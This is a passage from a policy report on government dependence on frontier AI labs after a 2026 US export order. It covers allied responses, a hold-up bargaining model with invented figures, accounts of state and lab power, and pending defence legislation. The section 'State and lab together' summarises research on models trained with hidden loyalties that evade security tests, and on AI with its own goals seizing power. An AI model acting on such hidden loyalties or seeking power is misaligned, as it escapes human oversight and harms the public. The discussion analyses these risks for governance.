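France has also limited its dependence on Mistral. Since December 2024 the ministry has run its own platform, GenIAl, on military infrastructure. The platform uses open-weight models, which the ministry regularly replaces, and LeMagIT reports that it had more than 100,000 users by the end of 2025. The civilian administration arranged only a trial of Mistral's proprietary models, lasting until June 2026, under the French Ministry of the Economy's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025).

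If Mistral stopped working with the French government, France would have fewer domestic alternatives than the Pentagon has. But Mistral is subject to French law, and it would lose a customer whose approval probably helps it sell to other governments.

### What allies did after the June cut-off

The Commerce Department's order applied to close allies as well as rivals. Much of the allied governments' response consisted of statements and studies. Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). The European Commission warned that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to the news site Minval Politika's summary of Financial Times reporting. In August the British government ordered a study of the economic damage if Anthropic and OpenAI's new models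 became unavailable (Fakti, *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*).

Britain's £1.6 billion for sovereign AI consists of a £500 million investment fund and a £1.1 billion hardware plan. Narayan already cited the hardware plan in his first response to the cut-off, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). The plan therefore cannot be counted as new money prompted by the cut-off.

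France's agreement with Mistral predated the order by six months. In September the French cloud company Numspot extended its partnership with Mistral to offer the lab's models to public bodies and regulated businesses (LeMagIT's *PaaS IA souveraine* (2026)). The French arms procurement agency is also reviewing its contract clauses so that they require open systems that can take AI from different suppliers, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026). The cut-off may have encouraged both steps, but France was already moving toward these changes.

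Anthropic immediately moved many Fable 5 users to another Claude model, running their new sessions on their default model or Opus 4.8, and advised developers to switch as well. There is little evidence that customers moved to European suppliers. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) states that French and German intelligence agencies "now partner with European companies", but this does not establish that they left an American lab, or that they did so because of the order. No well-documented case has emerged of a foreign bank, hospital or power company abandoning American models because of the order.

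*What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) attributes the small disruption from the ban to how new Fable 5 was. The small disruption is therefore weak evidence that foreign users could cope with a longer ban.

### The home government's power

If a British ministry had signed a contract guaranteeing it Fable 5 for five years, Anthropic would have had to break either the contract or US law on 12 June, and breaking US law could have brought criminal penalties. The contract might have excused Anthropic for stopping the service. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) urges lawyers to review clauses on export controls, suspension and events beyond a supplier's control. If no clause applied, a British court could award the ministry damages, but it could not make the US government permit the service.

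A copy of a model on British servers would be harder to cut off. But sending a model's weights abroad is much more clearly an export than answering questions online, so a lab would probably need US permission to install the copy. Washington could also block later updates. If an American cloud company hosted the model, US authorities could demand data the company stores in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

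Britain also cannot protect itself as the Pentagon did, by buying from several American labs, because Washington can restrict all of them. Washington's September request about AISI covered both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was somewhat encouraged that Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from Americans too. That means a ban on allies also harms the United States, but it does not protect allies' access to models with a short list of approved users, such as Mythos 5, which selected US institutions got back before the ban on foreigners ended.

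An agreement that bound Washington to keep supplying another government could offer that government more protection than a contract with a lab. Britain did not get an exemption in June despite its existing technology agreement with the United States, which promotes exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models", according to the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*.

### What stays foreign in a domestic model

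An order like June's could not reach a French model on French servers, but Mistral still depends on foreign suppliers. Clubic's *Le Français Mistral AI signe un accord majeur et historique* (2026) notes that the ministry chose Mistral despite its ties to American companies such as Nvidia. If the United States stopped chip exports, the chips already in French data centres would keep working. France would have trouble replacing them or training larger models, so it would fall behind over years rather than lose a model overnight.

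Britain hopes to gain some power over the chip supply. Its hardware plan includes up to £400 million to buy new types of chips, and ministers want British companies to make technologies that other countries cannot do without. If American labs came to need those chips, Washington would have more to lose by cutting Britain off. This is still an ambition, and it would not have helped in June.

Cloud hosting is easier to source domestically. Numspot's French backers include Bouygues Telecom and Dassault Systèmes, and its service is designed to meet SecNumCloud, the French state's security standard. The armed forces can also use their own data centres. But a French host still needs chips, which it probably buys from the same foreign manufacturers.

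Training methods are harder to trace. Researchers everywhere build on published work, which no government can take back, but frontier labs keep many of their newest techniques secret. Solicitors Journal compares the June order with US controls on encryption in the 1990s, which failed once the technology was freely available worldwide. Frontier models are easier to control because labs can keep the weights to themselves and running the models usually takes a data centre. Open models weaken that control because anyone can download their weights, but many of the strongest are Chinese, and Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to Britain's Alan Turing Institute, warned the Lords against relying on them.

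He proposed a British model that the institute could train "for millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". The minister promised only to look into it. In October the science advisers also suggested exploring a publicly governed model for researchers, start-ups and public services. A model trained on that budget would probably not match the leading American models, but it could keep a service such as the job-seekers' assistant running if the US government cut off access again.

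## Four accounts of where mutual dependence leads

When a British ministry builds a service around Claude, or a Pentagon command works with ChatGPT, it spends money on things that are useful mainly with that supplier. A lab makes a similar commitment when it trains a model for one customer. Writers on AI disagree about who gains power as a result. Some expect the state to control the labs without owning them, while others expect the labs to gain a hold over the state. A third group fears that the two will join forces and escape outside checks. The least worried group sees this as ordinary defence contracting. Each prediction depends on which side would suffer more if the relationship ended.

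### The hold-up problem

Before an agency builds its work around a model, it can choose among labs and bargain for good terms. Afterwards, it would lose much of what it invested if it switched labs, so the lab can demand terms more favorable to itself, until staying would cost the agency more than leaving. Economists call this the hold-up problem. It can also hurt a lab that has built a version only one government can use, because that government can then demand a lower price or a looser usage policy.

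The numbers in this example are invented. To change suppliers, an agency would have to spend $30 million on migration and lose $10 million worth of useful work in each of the six months the move takes. Leaving would cost $30 million + (6 × $10 million) = $90 million. If the lab demands new terms that are worse for the agency by less than $90 million, the agency does better to accept them.

The lab is unlikely to get the full $90 million, because it would also lose from a break. Suppose it would lose $40 million in future profit. If the two sides bargain equally well, each gets half the benefit of staying together. The agency then gives up half the difference between the two exit costs, or ($90 million − $40 million) ÷ 2 = $25 million. If the lab's exit cost is higher than the agency's, the lab makes the concession.

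| Invented case | Agency's exit cost | Lab's exit cost | Result of an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute | $90 million | $40 million | Agency concedes $25 million |
| Old model keeps running during the migration | $30 million | $40 million | Lab concedes $5 million |
| Ready substitute | $14 million | $40 million | Lab concedes $13 million |
| No substitute, but the state may punish the lab | $90 million | $140 million | Lab concedes $25 million |
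| Ready substitute, and the state may punish the lab | $14 million | $140 million | Lab concedes $63 million |

If the agency has a ready substitute, meaning a rival's model it has already approved and tested, migration in the example costs $10 million and takes one month, during which the agency loses $4 million worth of work. The agency would then accept at most $14 million in worse terms rather than switch, down from $90 million. The case in which the old model keeps running resembles Claude Gov, which Anthropic could not switch off.

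To add coercion, suppose the lab expects a one-in-ten chance that the state will respond to a break with a supply-chain-risk designation or an export order that costs the lab $1 billion. That adds $100 million to the lab's expected loss from a break. The agency is as dependent as before, but now the lab has to give way. If the courts reduced the chance of punishment to one in twenty, both exit costs would be $90 million and neither side would have to concede anything.

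This simple model predicts that two sides will reach a deal if both would lose from a break, but Anthropic and the Pentagon did not reach one. Each may have cared more about the two disputed uses than about what it would lose from a break, or may have expected the other to give in.

Coercion can also hurt the state later, because a lab that expects harsh treatment has less reason to invest in clearances and special models for the government. The Congressional Research Service quotes a letter to Congress from former defence officials, academics and technology policy leaders, who warned that this is "not a marketplace any serious entrepreneur or investor can build around". Investors still bought Anthropic's shares, but mostly for its private-sector business, so a better test of the warning will be whether labs keep building models that only governments can use.

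### Control without ownership

Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, expect the US government to take control of frontier AI gradually, without buying the labs. They reason that private American labs lead the field, that the labs' models will affect the balance of power, and that Washington treats military and technological superiority as a top priority. They therefore expect officials to intervene more as each new danger appears.

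Cheng and Katzke list thirteen groups of policy levers. The government could monitor a lab's daily operations, restrict its customers or releases, limit its computing power, vet its staff, classify its research or buy its shares. Most groups include measures ranging from ordinary regulation to near-direct command. Officials would combine enough of these measures to meet the current danger and take over a lab completely only as a last resort.

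They think full nationalisation is unlikely because several labs belong to companies worth more than $1 trillion and are closely tied to those companies' other businesses. One of them also wrote, in a reply to a reader, that the government probably wants to control only certain uses, such as weapons and cyber operations, and can do so without owning the labs.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts a faster and more complete change. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* essays, he expects that by 2027 or 2028 the government will have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Congress would spend trillions of dollars, the core researchers would move to a secure site, and the leading labs would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). The government might not formally own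 the result, and he compares the likely relationship to the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

Aschenbrenner argues that private labs cannot protect their weights from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command what may become the most powerful military weapon. He also thinks competing start-ups would be tempted to rush past safety problems.

Events in 2026 fit Cheng and Katzke's account better. The government used an export order to cut off a lab's customers, obtained promises of early access to new models and threatened to use the Defense Production Act, all without owning a share. These measures came earlier than in Cheng and Katzke's illustrative scenarios, the first of which is set in 2027. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) draws a similar lesson from nuclear technology and space launch, where the state took control of strategic uses but did not own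 the underlying science.

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the blogger Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts against events up to 21 May 2026. He found no merger of the labs, no trillions of dollars from Congress and no use of the Defense Production Act for such a project. He calls this verdict provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2027 or later. The June export order, issued three weeks after his cut-off date, restricted sales but did not create a joint project.

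Some critics think the prediction of soft nationalisation goes too far, and others think it doesn't go far enough. One reader told Cheng and Katzke that officials would overcome the legal and economic obstacles to nationalisation if they became truly alarmed about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Cheng and Katzke replied that officials would take years to become that alarmed and would try milder measures first.

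On the other side, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the government would need companies' willing cooperation, because it has had little experience of large nationalisations for decades and its powers under the Defense Production Act are limited. The Anthropic dispute supports this objection. Officials could stop the sale of two models within hours, but months of pressure did not get them the contract clause they wanted, and a court struck down their broadest measures. Making unwilling researchers build a good model would be even harder.

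State ownership is still possible. In *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*, Williams (2026) reported that a Senate panel wanted an oversight board, briefings to Congress and limits on the Pentagon's direct investments in companies. The proposal covers private companies in general, so it is not evidence that the Pentagon plans to buy a stake in a frontier lab.

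### Leverage for the labs

One account holds that the labs have bargaining power because the government cannot build a frontier model itself. An official who needs the best model must deal with the few companies that have one. Those companies earn very little of their income from government, so they can refuse terms that a traditional arms maker would have to accept.

Companies can also influence the people who write the terms. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) studied nine AI companies that had recently won awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a large stake in a company that had. Their annual spending on defence lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Between 2022 and 2024, they and their employees increased their campaign contributions to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy by about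 60 per cent. The Army also swore in four technology executives, including Palantir's Shyam Sankar, to advise on its use of technology.

These figures are evidence of effort more than success. The *Bulletin* notes that the five largest defence contractors spend far more. Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, told the magazine that industry now helps shape security policy and that leading AI companies present heavy regulation as a security risk. But Washington also wants to stay ahead of China, so light regulation may reflect what officials already believed.

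*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes strategy games in which players acted as governments and AI companies. In the later stages, the companies gained substantial economic and political influence. Players very rarely invoked the Defense Production Act, but the Pentagon threatened to use it in its first major dispute with a lab. The players may therefore have been less willing to coerce companies than real officials are, which would mean the games overstated corporate power.

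The demand for Claude Mythos is better evidence that a lab can gain leverage. Agencies sought the model despite the Pentagon dispute because no rival could yet match it. But Anthropic expected rivals to catch up within a year, and the Pentagon took only about seven months to replace Claude. A lab's leverage seems to last only as long as its lead, so it would last longer if one lab pulled permanently ahead, perhaps by using its own models to speed up its research.

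### State and lab together

People outside both the government and the lab may have the most to fear from a close partnership between the two. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power even in an established democracy. A coup normally needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, who can stop it if enough of them refuse. AI systems that do their jobs would remove that protection.

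They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone inside a lab could train models with a hidden loyalty that security tests miss. Or a few people could keep the best systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and break into networks better than anyone who opposed them. A partnership between officials and a lab would make this easier, because it would combine the officials' legal authority and access to the armed forces with the lab's models.

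Nothing in the public record suggests that anyone in the United States is planning such a coup, but the 2026 cases are evidence that some outside checks on government AI are weak. Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses an installed model. Senator Warren had to ask for the text of the Pentagon's eight classified-network agreements, and Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to new models for a time. Labs also limit their strongest cyber models to selected users. Each restriction has a reasonable purpose, such as protecting secrets or keeping criminals away from dangerous tools, but together they leave fewer outsiders able to notice abuse.

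The argument's main weakness is that it assumes AI that can do most of the work of soldiers and officials. The models in these cases mostly summarise, analyse and write code, and people still have to carry out orders. The leading lab in classified work also spent 2026 fighting the government in court rather than colluding with it. Judges ruled against the president's order, employees protested and voters changed the majority in Congress.

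A contributor to the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that the plotters would also have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, with few people left to control those systems, so AI with goals of its own could take power instead. That risk makes an attempt more dangerous for everyone, but it also gives a careful plotter a reason not to try.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar share Aschenbrenner's fear that an individual chief executive could use superintelligence to overthrow the government, but they disagree with him about how to prevent it. Aschenbrenner would put the technology under one government chain of command, in a merged project that would leave the government with only one supplier. *AI-enabled coups* instead recommends that several parties have access to the best systems, that auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems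 from several independent suppliers.

### An ordinary defence market

The Pentagon has bought complicated products from private companies for generations, and one account holds that it should buy AI models the same way it buys aircraft. Officials state what they need, companies compete, and the Pentagon changes suppliers if it is unhappy. A company that dislikes a project can decline it, as Google did when it left the drone-swarm contest. Hegseth took this position when he told Anthropic that he had many other vendors.

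The best evidence for this account is how quickly the market responded. Within about two months of Trump's order, three rival labs had agreed to supply models for classified networks, and the Pentagon then replaced Claude during a war.

Competition in defence can disappear, however. In autumn 1993, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, deputy defence secretary William Perry told about two dozen industry executives at a Pentagon dinner to prepare for deep and lasting budget cuts. Two decades of mergers reduced the industry from more than 75 firms to five, which now receive about a third of the Pentagon's annual contract spending. Frontier AI already has few leading labs, and the cost of computing could force some of them out. But military spending on AI is growing, so the labs do not face the shrinking market that drove the earlier mergers.

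Congress could weaken competition among AI labs. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to exempt AI from some competition law. An exemption could help labs agree on safety measures, but if it were too broad, they could also agree on prices or on which uses to refuse. Having several suppliers would then protect an agency less.

The comparison with arms makers also fails because the government has a different kind of leverage over each. Lockheed Martin depends on the US government for most of its sales, so the government can discipline it by buying less. Anthropic earns so little from government contracts that officials put pressure on it by threatening its private business instead, which an ordinary customer who rejects a seller's terms has no power to do.

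### Remedies and the costs they change

**Interchangeable interfaces.** An agency can require its software to use the same request format for every lab's model. In the invented example, if this halved the cost and time of migration, the agency's exit cost would fall from $90 million to $45 million. Staff would still have to test and rewrite prompts, and the shared format would not improve a weak replacement model.

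Congress has already taken a small step towards this. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the intelligence agencies' chief information officer to write model contract terms that reduce dependence on proprietary information and encourage competition, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), though agencies do not have to use them.

**Standing reserve suppliers.** An agency can pay a second lab to keep a tested and approved model ready. This lowers the migration cost, the number of months the switch takes and the loss in each of those months. In the example, it saves $76 million if a break occurs, so a hypothetical retainer of $6 million a year would pay for itself if the chance of a break were above about 8 per cent a year. It would also strengthen the agency's bargaining position even in years without a break, though it would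 make the agency's threats against any one lab more credible.

**Limits set by Congress.** A law on surveillance or autonomous weapons would not change the cost of migration, but it would make a break less likely because officials and labs would no longer have to negotiate those limits. Every supplier would face the same rule, so a cautious lab would not lose work to a more permissive one. The law would also address the Pentagon's complaint that executives were making decisions that belong to elected officials.

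The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could write the Pentagon's weapons directive into law or restrict funds for particular uses of AI. The first option would not have settled the dispute with Anthropic, because the directive already permits weapons that choose their own targets. The Pentagon must also report to Congress every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

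**Independent evaluators.** Outside experts could test replacement models before an agency needs them. If that cut the example's six months to four, the agency's exit cost would fall to $70 million. Evaluators could also help settle claims about sabotage that neither a lab nor the Pentagon can judge impartially. They would need secure access to classified tasks and protection from both the lab and the agency. The White House Accord's external auditors have no legal backing.

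**State-run models.** A government that owns the data centres and has a permanent right to the weights does not need a lab's daily consent. The administration asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, which is more than Anthropic's revenue for the 12 months to September 2026. This infrastructure would reduce the state's dependence on private cloud companies, but the state would still need chips, and probably weights from a lab or an open-model developer. Owning part of the supply chain moves the dependence elsewhere, as France's reliance on foreign chips shows. If the state's own model were weaker than the labs', the state would also suffer a permanent loss of capability to avoid a temporary one.

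None of these remedies directly limits the state's power to punish a lab, although clearer laws on use would give the state fewer occasions to use that power. Congress could limit it by narrowing the supply-chain-risk statutes or requiring a hearing before a designation. The Congressional Research Service lists oversight of the Pentagon's designation power as an option. In the example, any measure that makes arbitrary punishment less likely would lower the lab's exit cost without changing the agency's.

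### Where the legislation stands

On 1 December 2026, Congress had not finished the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027, the yearly law that sets Pentagon policy. By mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on the final text in late November.

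A House Armed Services Committee subcommittee draft included a programme for reporting AI incidents, a framework for deploying new models quickly and an update of the policy on autonomous systems. Faster deployment would make it easier for the government to switch suppliers if it applied equally to a new supplier's models, but harder if it favoured updates from existing suppliers. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. Any of these provisions could change or be dropped in the negotiations.

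Both versions also contain "right to repair" provisions, which would help the military maintain equipment without the manufacturer. By default, these provisions would give the government rights to use technical data for its own purposes, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). If similar rights covered specially trained models, another contractor could maintain a model after its developer left. The provisions probably do not reach that far, and Mike Rogers, the House committee's chairman, has cast doubt on whether major repair reforms will survive.

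| Measure | Status on 1 December 2026 | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Model contract terms for intelligence agencies | In the 2026 act, but optional | Migration cost |
| Standard assessment of the Pentagon's AI models | Required by the 2026 act | Testing time, and confidence in a replacement |
| AI provisions in the 2027 defence bill | Under negotiation | Deployment time, incident reporting and weapons policy |
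| Slotkin's, Schiff's and Gillibrand's bills | Introduced, not known to have passed | Permitted military uses |
| FRONTIER Act | Under revision in the House | Outside audits and incident reports |

The 2026 act requires a standard assessment and also created a committee of senior Pentagon officials to make policy on advanced AI, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI. A common assessment could help officials compare a supplier's model with its replacement.

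MeriTalk describes three Democratic bills that would put some of the disputed limits into law. Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would bar the Pentagon from using AI to authorise nuclear launches, carry out lethal drone strikes without explicit human authorisation or conduct mass surveillance. Adam Schiff's bill would give a named human commander the final decision on any use of force by autonomous or semi-autonomous AI weapons. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would restrict domestic surveillance, AI in nuclear deployment and fully autonomous weapons.

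Slotkin's and Gillibrand's bills cover both uses that Anthropic refused, while Schiff's covers weapons. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called in October for limits in the defence authorisation bill itself. Limits there would have a better chance of becoming law, because Congress passes that bill every year and most separate bills fail.

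The FRONTIER Act applies to AI developers generally. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the act in November to expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not accepted the changes.

Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed by then. Democratic sponsors will have more votes, but Trump can still veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any new law uncertain. Until Congress acts, the limits on military AI will still depend largely on Pentagon policy and on contracts that most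 outsiders cannot read.
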